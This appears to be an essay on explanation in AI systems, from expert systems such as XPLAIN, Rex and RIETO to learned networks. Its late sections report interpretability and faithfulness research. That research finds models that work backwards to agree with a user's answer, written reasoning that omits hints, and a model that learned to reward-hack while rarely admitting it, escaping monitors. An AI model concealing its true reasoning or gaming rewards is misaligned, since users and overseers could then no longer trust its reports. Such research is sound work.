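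The saving is probably largest in fields with good textbooks or schematics, where a reviewer can compare each statement with its source. It is much smaller where experts rely on associations. A language model will readily generate a mechanism for why a sign is moderately specific to digitalis, and a cardiologist who never reasoned from any mechanism cannot easily check it. This makes Clancey's rationalizations very easy to produce. A builder can reduce the risk by requiring a source for every drafted link and constant, and by leaving an association unexplained when the source gives no cause.

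## Whether justifications help the people who use them

Builders do this extra modelling to help the people who read the explanations, but Swartout's 1983 article on XPLAIN reports no test of whether it helped them. He called XPLAIN's explanations superior to the old Advisor's, and supported this by printing examples from both programs and pointing out what the older ones lacked. Most readers who compare the examples would probably agree. The examples show that XPLAIN gives medical reasons that the old Advisor could not, but they don't show what physicians do after reading those reasons. The informal trials of 1979 don't show this either, because they used the old Advisor and collected users' questions, not their reactions to XPLAIN's answers.

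Swartout expected explanations to build trust, let suspicious users examine the advice, and help people notice when they had pushed a system beyond its narrow expertise. An explanation could build trust without doing the other two, and users ought to lose trust in a system that is giving bad advice.

*The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations* points out that ever since MYCIN, people had assumed that knowledge-based systems should explain themselves, although no theory justified users' reliance on the explanations. Of the researchers who did test users, some asked them what they wanted, some recorded whether they accepted a system's advice, and a few looked at how well they solved problems with its help. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

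### What physicians asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked physicians what they would require of a computer program that gave clinical advice. Of the 146 who answered, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford and filled in the questionnaire before it began. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members and local physicians who had not registered, and they made up 41 percent of the 149 Teach and Shortliffe had written to.

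The questionnaire listed 15 demands that a physician might make of such a program. The ratings could range from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the averages:

| The program should | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
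| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Physicians ranked explanation first among their demands, well ahead of freedom from error. These ratings are consistent, since a doctor who expects a program to be wrong occasionally has good reason to want to see the reasons for its conclusions. The demands varied little between specialties, or between academic and private physicians. Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again after the course. Their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of importance was the same.

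These figures measure stated preference. Asking for a feature on a questionnaire takes little effort, while reading an explanation during a busy clinic takes time. Nearly half of the physicians (46 percent) had no experience with computers, so many of them were rating a kind of program they had never used. The item about explanation also didn't distinguish a trace from a justification, so a physician who gave it the top rating might have been content with MYCIN's WHY command.

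Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians will reject a system that gives its advice dogmatically, even if it is very accurate. The ratings make this plausible but can't establish it, because the questionnaire didn't present physicians with such a system. Teach and Shortliffe also warn in a footnote that they cannot generalize with certainty to the country's physicians, but in their recommendations they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. The warning is safer to follow, because everyone in the sample was connected with one medical school or interested enough in computing to attend a course on it.

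### What changed auditors' minds

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) studied how people responded to explanations they had read. Twenty practising auditors, who check companies' accounts, evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. The system offered traces, justifications and strategic explanations, and Ye and Johnson measured how these changed the auditors' beliefs about its conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most.

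The experiment started from a theoretical model of argument. The best-known such model, by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, separates a claim from the *data* it rests on, the *warrant* that connects the two, and the *backing* that supports the warrant. In the digitalis example, the claim is that the patient should get a lower dose, and the data are a calcium level of 13. The warrant is the rule that high calcium calls for less of the drug, and the backing is that calcium and digitalis both increase automaticity. A trace can supply everything except the backing. This may be why the justifications did best, since repeating a rule gives someone who doubts it no new reason to accept it.

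This result is encouraging for the method behind XPLAIN and EES, because an ordinary rule base can't produce the kind of explanation that changed professionals' beliefs most. But twenty auditors are a small sample, and a change of belief is an improvement only if the conclusion is well founded. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply to other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences, and can't readily be checked for correctness. Users in those fields would also find it hardest to discover that a persuasive system had misled them.

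A dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, found that justifications had a similarly strong influence on what users thought of a system. They even affected ratings of things they didn't change, such as ease of use. People who received justifications apparently formed a better opinion of the whole program. This makes opinions a poor measure of an explanation's value, because a user who likes a system more may also examine its advice less.

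### When users ask, and what it costs them

A justification can't help a user who never reads it. In a 1999 review of experiments, mostly on expert systems and similar programs, Gregor and Benbasat, in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, identified three situations in which explanations matter to users:

- They notice something that seems wrong or surprising.
- They want to learn about the subject.
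- They need a particular piece of information to do their own part of the work.

The first situation matches the participant in 1979 who asked how the Advisor had calculated its body store goal because the figure was lower than expected. *The Use of Expert System Shells in Education* (Valley, 1990) describes a tool built for the second. A *shell* is an expert system without its knowledge base, so that others can add knowledge of their own field. Unlike XPLAIN, Valley's shell let pupils question the knowledge itself, and follow up each answer, without first running a consultation. Teachers with experience of such shells thought that it could be useful throughout the school curriculum, but measuring what pupils learned would have been a stronger test.

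Gregor studied the third situation in a field experiment, reported in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*. The 41 participants used a working system for personal financial planning. They used explanations more on problems that required cooperation, where the user and the system both contributed to the solution. This effect was stronger among those who had explored the explanations more fully in an earlier, guided stage.

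Gregor also found that people who used explanations more often were better at solving the problems. This comes closer to showing a benefit than the physicians' preferences or the auditors' beliefs do. But the participants chose how often to look at the explanations, so the explanations may have improved their work, or careful people may have both read more of them and planned better. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to randomly assign who gets explanations.

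Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people won't use explanations if getting them takes "too much" effort. Gregor connects this with the *production paradox* from research on help systems, in which people busy with a task tend not to stop and learn something that would help them do it better. The dissertation on explanation found differences between explanations that appeared automatically and those users had to call up, which suggests that even a single keystroke can affect whether somebody looks.

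By this standard, getting explanations from XPLAIN took a lot of effort. Users had to request each reason separately and enter a programming command to see how it had calculated a dose. Gregor and Benbasat recommend showing explanations automatically where this isn't too obtrusive, or putting them behind links in the text.

They also recommend explanations that fit the user's current situation over general ones. Swartout, however, regarded XPLAIN's general account of what makes a finding a sensitivity as one of its main improvements. These views probably differ because readers need explanations for different tasks. A physician about to prescribe needs to know why this patient's potassium matters, but the general account is more useful to a student or to a physician wondering which conditions the program covers.

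Showing more text also has a drawback. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, report the view that an explanation badly suited to its reader may be worse than none. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for a US research programme on explainable AI, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) describe one way this can happen. When somebody explains something the listener already understands, the listener may take it as a sign of having misunderstood. A cardiologist who gets a full account of automaticity with every potassium reading might start looking for a complication that isn't there, or stop reading the explanations.

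### Persuasion and wrong advice

Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Persuasion is useful when the advice is right, but when it is wrong, a persuasive justification may get a physician to accept a dose they would have questioned if the program had printed only a number. On average, the physicians in the survey thought it somewhat unlikely that consultation systems would erode their judgement and lead to "cookbook medicine", but their answers varied widely, and people can't easily predict how much a good argument will sway them.

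Lacave and Díez take the opposite view, that without explanations users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would hesitate to accept a correct one. A user may be able to check the reason for a recommendation even when they can't check the recommendation itself. A physician can't immediately verify that 0.20 is the right dose, but may well know that low potassium, not high, makes digitalis more dangerous.

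Whether the reason exposes the mistake depends on what has gone wrong:

- **The stated reason is false.** If a builder has reversed the potassium link, a physician who knows the pharmacology can see the error in the explanation.
- **The reason is true but does not apply to this patient.** For example, the calcium reading may come from a sample that the laboratory has since declared unreliable. The explanation tells the physician which reading to doubt.
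- **The reason is true and applies, but the amount is wrong.** The account of automaticity would be the same for a reduction of 20 percent and one of 60 percent.
- **Something is missing.** If the model lacks hypoxemia, every reason the advisor gives may be correct, and the dose may still be too high.

In the last two cases the justification is sound but incomplete, and it may reassure the physician without helping. It lacks a *rebuttal*, the part of Toulmin's model that states when the claim would not hold. Lacave and Díez similarly propose that a system should report the findings that count against its conclusion, and what it would have concluded if some findings had been different. XPLAIN's answers gave only the reasons in favour of each check.

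Justifications also protect less against mistakes if users mostly ask for them when something surprises them, because a "why?" command then helps mainly with mistakes they already half suspect. A physician who has forgotten about potassium will see nothing odd in an unreduced dose, so won't ask about it. Automatic explanations would reach this physician but give everyone else more to read.

A calculation shows why acceptance is an unreliable measure. Suppose a system's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases, and users who reject it decide for themselves and are right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the advice was right. The following table uses invented acceptance rates.

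| Out of 100 cases | No explanation | Explanation that makes all advice more convincing | Explanation that helps users tell right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 48 | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 12 | 16 | 6 |
| All advice accepted | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Correct final decisions | 76 | 78 | 85 |

The merely convincing explanation leads to seven fewer correct decisions than the other one, and users accept wrong advice far more often with it. An experimenter who counted only acceptances would still prefer it, because users accept the advice 80 times with it and 70 times with the other.

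The merely convincing explanation still does slightly better than no explanation, because in this example the system is right more often than its users. In general, if *p* is the system's accuracy, *q* is the users' own accuracy and an explanation raises the acceptance of all advice by *d*, the share of correct decisions changes by

*d*(*p* − *q*)

With *d* = 0.2, *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7, the gain is 0.02, or two cases in a hundred. If the system were right in only 60 of the hundred cases, the same persuasion would lead to two fewer correct decisions. So the objection is strongest for a system that is weaker than its users, or for a strong one used outside its field. The gain in the table also includes four more cases in which a user follows wrong advice, which matters a good deal if the advice is a dose of a dangerous drug.

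### What newer experiments add

Mueller and colleagues, who include William Clancey, who worked on NEOMYCIN, recommend evaluating how the person and the machine perform together, not just how each performs alone. They think persuasion should come only from understanding how a system works and what mistakes it can make. The tasks they consider promising include having people predict what a system will decide and find its faults. To test both the objection and the reply with XPLAIN, an experimenter could put a few errors into the domain model, give one group of physicians justifications and another group traces, and count separately how often each group accepted the good doses and caught the bad ones.

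Fouilhé and colleagues recently studied explanations in a different system, one used for planning. People who received conversational explanations rated them as more helpful than another group rated template explanations, but they did not make significantly better plans. This is good evidence that an explanation can please users without improving their decisions. The study doesn't show that such explanations make people accept wrong advice, because it compared two ways of presenting the same calculated answers.

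*Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* used the kind of prediction task that Mueller and colleagues favour. Readers made mistakes where ChatGPT's English did not match the logic. This lends some support to the objection, since the readers seem to have trusted inaccurate wording that they could not easily check.

Neither result applies directly to a physician using XPLAIN. The planners were not experts, while a cardiologist can check a stated reason against years of knowledge and so has a better chance of catching a false one. The planning study also varied only the style of the explanations. It did not compare reasons drawn from the facts of a field with a plain list of the steps, so it doesn't show whether justifications are worth the work of building a domain model.

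A false statement in an explanation also has different implications in each kind of system. When a language model writes the explanation, the error may be only in the wording, and the calculated answer may still be sound. In XPLAIN or PEA, a false statement normally comes from the knowledge base that also produced the advice, so the advice may be wrong too. A physician who had learned to overlook occasional strange remarks from a planning assistant that uses a language model would make a serious mistake by overlooking a strange claim about potassium from XPLAIN.

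## Explaining systems built without a recorded design

XPLAIN draws its advice and explanations from one knowledge base, but most programs do not. Their builders either wrote the code by hand without recording their reasons or trained the system on data. Anyone who wants to explain such a system has to look for the reasons after it is finished.

### Working backwards from the code

Swartout considered whether a program could do XPLAIN's work in reverse. Such a program would start with finished code and group the steps under more and more general goals, much as a parser does with the words of a sentence, to build a tree like XPLAIN's design record. He found the idea "enticing" because it might make any program explainable, even if its writer had not thought about explanation.

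Swartout decided against analysing existing code to recover its design because code keeps only a small part of the knowledge that went into writing it. The analyser would need facts and principles about as extensive as XPLAIN's, and several designs might still fit the same code. Someone who had those facts and principles could more easily derive a new program from them, without having to guess its design.

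The old Digitalis Advisor's factor of 0.67 for myxedema shows how the guess can be wrong. The builders had classed myxedema as a sensitivity, but the number fits equally well with Swartout's later finding that the condition slows removal of the drug. An analyser with up-to-date pharmacology would attribute the factor to slower removal. The physician would then get a better medical reason than the builders had, but a false account of the program's design.

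Southwick distinguishes an account of how a system reasoned from a hypothesis that explains an observation. For example, if a dog comes in soaking wet, its owner may suppose that it is raining, but the dog might have been in a pond. A design recovered from code is also a hypothesis of this sort, and a builder's notes would provide a direct way to check it.

Swartout was right that the analyser needs knowledge from outside the code, as Clancey found with MYCIN's meningitis rules. But he compared the work needed for two projects that both start with nothing, so he assumed that somebody must build the model specially. That assumption can be wrong. If a hospital already has a causal model of digitalis from another project, the analyser can use it with little extra work. A language model may also be able to draft part of such a model for a specialist to check.

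The case for deriving a new program is also weaker when the old one has to stay. An organization may have tested the old program for years or obtained approval for it, and a new program would explain only its own reasoning. But an existing model isn't enough to determine which design the builders had in mind, and it may contain only facts. A circuit schematic, for example, includes the components and their connections but no methods for finding a fault.

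The analyser could still be useful without recovering the true design. If its only principle for reducing a dose required a sensitivity, and its model correctly did not list myxedema as one, it would find no justification for the line with 0.67, which a programmer could then investigate.

### Rex and the concrete dam

Michael Wick and William Thompson gave up trying to recover the design. In a *reconstructive explanation*, a separate process builds a case for the conclusion after the expert system has reached it. They introduced their explainer, Rex, in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989). Their longer article, *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), argues that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users, because they were little more than traces of detailed steps.

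According to Lacave and Díez, Rex works in stages:

1. The expert system solves the problem and supplies clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter selects the clues to pass on, taking into account the restrictions of the problem.
3. The explanation module searches its own body of knowledge for concepts that connect and justify those clues.
4. Another module turns the result into English.

Rex builds a path from the input data to the conclusion the expert system has already reached. In one case, a concrete dam was under excessive load. The findings included broken drainage pipes in the foundation, slow drainage, high water pressure beneath the dam, and downstream sliding. The expert system concluded that water had eroded the soil under the dam. Rex connected these in a causal story in which erosion broke the pipes, which slowed drainage, and the resulting buildup of pressure under the dam pushed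 it downstream.

An engineer can check each link in that story and follow it more easily than a list of rules. But the expert system may have worked differently, by matching the same findings to a stored pattern without representing how one finding led to the next.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the steps the expert system took the *line of reasoning* and the case built afterwards for its answer the *line of explanation*. Because the two are separate, the explainer can justify the answer by a simpler method if users couldn't follow the one the program used. Rex also lets the builder decide how closely the explanation follows the trace, so an engineer can get a closer account than an end user.

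Rex also has the advantage of not requiring changes to the expert system. Barzilay and colleagues observe that builders had not been eager to adopt EES, whose abstract representations can seem a needless burden to someone who only needs the program to reason well. They mention a popular textbook that stresses the importance of explanation twice in its introduction but does not discuss it again in 600 pages.

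They object, however, that Rex has to repeat much of the expert system's work. Finding a causal chain from the data to a diagnosis is very similar to making the diagnosis, so whoever builds the explainer must also encode a good deal of engineering or medical knowledge. In their own Security Assistant, the expert system fills in the model used for explanations while it reasons, so no later search for a path is needed. The explanation's content still comes from what the program found.

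### Explaining a lathe plan without a trace

*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) went further than Rex and used no trace. It describes RIETO, a tool that explains plans for cutting metal on a lathe, a machine that spins a workpiece against a cutting tool. RIETO takes the problem, the finished plan and a knowledge base that includes notes and sources from when the knowledge was collected. It would treat a plan written by a person in the same way.

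In a sample session, the user asks RIETO why the cutting insert for the second cut is size 15. RIETO replies that cuts with a medium chip section should use a square insert of size 15. The user asks why that recommendation is valid, then asks for the source of the answer. RIETO names a textbook on lathes as the source, which XPLAIN could not have done.

To answer "why?" about a value in the plan, RIETO applies four tests to its rules and recommendations:

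- **Pertinence:** it must concern the value in question.
- **Adequacy:** its conditions must hold for this workpiece.
- **Consistency:** its conclusion must agree with the whole proposed plan.
- **Specificity:** among those left, RIETO prefers the one closest to the case.

Suppose the workpiece is cast iron and the plan sets the cutting speed at 500. RIETO's recommendation that the speed for cast iron should be below 600 passes the tests and becomes the explanation. If the plan had set the speed at 800 and no other recommendation supported it, RIETO would report that it could not justify the value and show the conflicting recommendation. A trace would have shown the rule that produced 800, even if that rule was wrong.

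Kühn and Birk ask whether this deceives the user, who has no guarantee that the system applied the displayed knowledge to this problem or will apply it to similar ones. They accept the objection for developers, who need a trace to check whether the system works correctly. For end users, they answer it by comparing three solutions: the one that works best in practice, the one the system proposed, and the one for which the explainer can make the strongest case. They argue that the user needs the last two to be close to the best solution, and that it matters less whether they are close to each other.

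Kühn and Birk add that the explainer's preferred solution is probably better, because the explainer can apply all the relevant knowledge to a single value, while the problem solver probably had to ignore some of it to finish a plan. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements. The explainer and the problem solver also use the same knowledge base, so a mistake in a recommendation could cause errors in both.

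Their claim that reconstruction isn't biased towards the system's answer also conflicts with one of RIETO's tests. The consistency test selects knowledge that supports the plan, and they acknowledge that this introduces a bias towards the plan. If one recommendation supports a speed of 500 and another opposes it, a plain "why?" brings up only the supporting one. To see the opposing one, the user has to ask "why not?" about another speed or request all the relevant information.

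### Human experts also reconstruct

Wick defends reconstruction by comparing it with how human experts explain their solutions. Experts who have solved a problem remember only some of the steps. When asked for an explanation, they combine what they remember with related knowledge, such as what they learned from textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom may partly explain why human explanations are so good. Most participants at a 1993 workshop agreed with him that explanation was a problem-solving task in its own right, a view that had caused heated discussion at workshops in 1988 and 1990.

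The comparison explains why reconstructed accounts are easy to follow, but such accounts can still be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them. Their explanations were fluent and sensible, but a shopkeeper who relied on them would have improved the wrong thing.

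Experts cannot explain steps they have forgotten, but a rule-based program can save every step it takes. Leaving those steps out of its explanation is therefore a choice, and the omission causes problems mainly in later cases.

Suppose an advisor should multiply the dose by 0.8 for high calcium and again by 0.8 for low potassium, but a programmer has accidentally deleted the calcium check. For a patient with both conditions, the advisor reduces the dose from 0.25 to 0.20 instead of 0.16. A reconstructive explainer given the patient's data and the reduced dose could easily find a path from high calcium through automaticity to a lower dose. A physician reading that explanation would conclude that the advisor takes calcium into account, but the advisor would give the full 0.25 to a patient with high calcium and normal potassium.

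Every medical statement in that explanation is true, and the physician was right to think that calcium calls for less digitalis. The physician's mistake was to draw a conclusion about the program from the explanation. A reconstructive explanation can help a user decide whether a particular answer is well supported, but it is little help in predicting what the system will do next. Builders could reduce the risk of this mistake by presenting the explanation as an independent argument for the answer, with the trace available beside it.

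### Why training leaves no record of reasons

With a handwritten program there was once a designer who had reasons, even if nobody wrote them down. A learned system has no equivalent for most of its behaviour. A neural network, for example, calculates its output from its input by a great many simple operations that use adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training begins with parameters that produce poor answers. The training program measures the error on some examples and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it:

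*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *g*

Here *w* is one parameter, *g* is the rate at which the error rises as *w* increases, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this update many times for every parameter.

Someone could save all these changes as a complete history of how the network developed. Each entry would show that a change was expected to reduce the error on certain examples. Unlike XPLAIN's record, this history would contain no facts about the heart or principles of treatment.

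A network trained on thousands of past prescriptions to recommend digitalis doses may learn to lower the dose when potassium is low, because the cardiologists who wrote the prescriptions did so. Their reason was automaticity, but the training data contain only patients and doses. If the examples came from the old Advisor instead, the network would also learn to reduce the dose for myxedema, and nothing would show that the reason for that reduction was wrong.

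Developers make decisions that they can record and justify, such as which data to use and what to count as an error. Some also write down principles they want a system to follow. These records explain why the developers trained the network as they did, but not what a particular parameter is for. No one designed that part of the network, so Swartout's problem of choosing between possible designs has no right answer here.

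Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes: measurements of which inputs affected an answer, traces of the computation inside the network, and the system's description of itself.

### Measuring which inputs mattered

The simplest way to measure an input's effect is to change it and see whether the output changes. This becomes harder when inputs interact. A common solution uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a total among people who produced it together. The method averages the difference each input makes over every order in which the inputs could be added.

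The doses from XPLAIN's rule for high calcium and low potassium, with a multiplier of 0.8 for each, provide a small example.

| Findings included | Recommended dose |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 |
| High calcium only | 0.20 |
| Low potassium only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.16 |

If calcium comes first, it lowers the dose by 0.05. If it comes after potassium, it lowers the dose from 0.20 to 0.16, a difference of 0.04. Its Shapley value is the average:

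(−0.05 − 0.04) / 2 = −0.045

Potassium gets the same value, and together they account for the whole reduction of 0.09. A physician can learn from this how much each finding affected the dose.

The Shapley values are calculated only from inputs and outputs, so they are the same for any system that recommends these four doses. XPLAIN reduces the dose because of a causal link to automaticity. A network might do so because it copied old prescriptions, or because low potassium coincided with another condition in its training data. The values also depend on what counts as leaving an input out. Here the baseline is normal calcium and potassium, but the choice is less obvious for other inputs, and some combinations may never occur in a real patient.

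*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues, 2015) describes systems trained to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. In the data, patients who also had asthma died less often than others, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that used predictions based on this pattern to decide whom to send home could have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

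Measuring how the inputs affect the prediction would correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk. This explains what caused the prediction, but it gives no reason to believe that asthma protects people. A physician noticed the problem only by comparing the pattern with medical knowledge from outside the system.

### Tracing a sum inside a language model

Input measurements treat the network as a closed box. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside one. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, with a method called *circuit tracing*. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers that people cannot read directly, so the researchers proceeded roughly as follows:

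1. They trained a more readable substitute to imitate part of the model. Its components, called *features*, tend to become active for things a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 6.
2. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced others and the final answer, and drew the result as a graph.
3. They grouped and labelled the features by looking at the texts that activated them.
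4. They strengthened or suppressed features in the original model to test whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

One prompt was 36 + 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the result and led to a feature for sums near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the result ended in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponded to carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, and separately learned to add by developing whatever internal method gave the right answers during training.

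The model's account is a reconstructive explanation. Its arithmetic is correct, so anyone who follows it will get 95. It would mislead only someone who wanted to know when the model might fail. The school method it describes gives the exact answer if each step is correct, but the model's own method depends on an estimate and may fail if that estimate is too far off.

An engineer can also justify the model's method. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the nearest one is the correct answer. For an estimate of 92, that is 95. But the trace shows only that two paths combined to produce the answer, so someone who understands numbers and has read the graph still has to explain why combining them works.

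In medicine that last step would be much harder. A trace might show a path from low potassium, through a feature for heart rhythm, to a lower dose. A physician would learn more from this than from the Shapley values, but would still have to ask whether the connection was medically sound or a coincidence in the data. The physician would also have to trust the researchers' label for the feature before relying on the trace.

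The substitute model only approximates the original, and the graphs leave out some of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. MYCIN's history tree, by comparison, listed every rule the program had tried, and a reader could identify each rule without interpretation.

### Asking the system

Asking a language model for its reasons takes far less work. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is more output from the same network, though a reader may mistake it for an execution trace. Later steps can depend on it, but the network can also use information that does not appear in the text.

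In one example from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers asked the model to work out the cosine of a large number, multiply it by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The trace indicated that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to choose 0.8. The written steps run in the usual order, so a reader who could not check the cosine would have had no reason to suspect this.

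Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out an influence that experimenters know about. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a user's opinion, while others involved misconduct, such as information the model was apparently not supposed to have. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged using it. They adjusted their scores for changes that happened by chance.

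| Result | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the hint, averaged over all types | 25% | 39% |
| Acknowledged hints involving misconduct | 20% | 29% |
| Relative fall in the rate on the harder set of questions | 44% | 32% |

Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in six artificial settings where picking a hinted wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to do this in more than 99 percent of cases. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the trick less than 2 percent of the time, so someone monitoring its written reasoning for cheating would almost always have missed it.

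*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by James Chua and Owain Evans, reports a more favourable figure for the same model. The experiment used cues such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When a cue changed R1's answer, R1 described the cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model not trained in written reasoning. The two studies used different cues and scoring, so neither percentage is a general measure of how faithful R1 is. In both, R1's accounts sometimes correctly reported an influence but often omitted it.

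The models could easily use these hints without writing anything down, which probably matters a great deal. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the research organization METR repeated this kind of test with hints that the models had to work through before they could use them, and reported that the written reasoning nearly always revealed the hint's role. A reader can therefore rely more on the written reasoning when the task is too hard for the model to do without it, but a simple influence, such as a tendency to agree with the user, may not appear in it.

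Even a full account of what caused a model's answer would not justify the answer. "I chose D because the professor did" may describe the cause accurately, but it gives the user no reason from physics or medicine to believe D. A model may also choose D because of the professor and then produce a sound argument for D. That argument is worth checking on its merits, as Rex's story about the dam would be, but the model might have produced an equally fluent argument for C if the professor had preferred C.

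Researchers have also begun to compare a model's reports about itself with its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the most favourable settings. So some reports depend on the internal state, but far too few for a user to rely on them.

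In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied the related question of which internal representations a model can verbalize. The answer affects which questions are worth asking a model, since it can hardly give a faithful report of something it can't put into words. But a particular answer may not mention a representation that the model can verbalize, or the representation may have had no effect on that answer. To find out whether it had an effect, researchers still have to intervene in the network, as they did with the sum.

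### Testing a learned answer against a domain model

None of these methods finds a justification inside the network, but a person can supply one from outside it. Wick suggested in 1994 that a reconstructive explainer could use other knowledge to try to justify rules that an expert system had learned from experience, and might uncover exceptions that the learning process had missed.

In the pneumonia case, an explainer with a causal model of the lungs would search for a path from asthma to a lower risk of death and find none. That failure would give a physician reason to examine the pattern before using it. If the model also covered hospital practice, the explainer might find a path through intensive care. The physician would then know that the low risk depends on the treatment, and that withholding it because of the low risk would be a serious mistake.

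Here it helps that the explainer is separate from the system, because a check is more useful if it doesn't share the system's errors. But a successful search supports only the answer, not how the network reached it. For a patient with low potassium, the network may have reached the same dose as XPLAIN by relying on the name of the hospital, and the path through automaticity would look just as convincing. To know whether the next patient was safe, a physician would also need input measurements or a trace.

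The check also has the drawback that Swartout identified, which is that somebody must have built the domain model. This is feasible for digitalis, but nobody has been able to write down the facts and principles behind many of the tasks that people give to neural networks, such as recognizing a face. That is a large part of why people train networks to do them.
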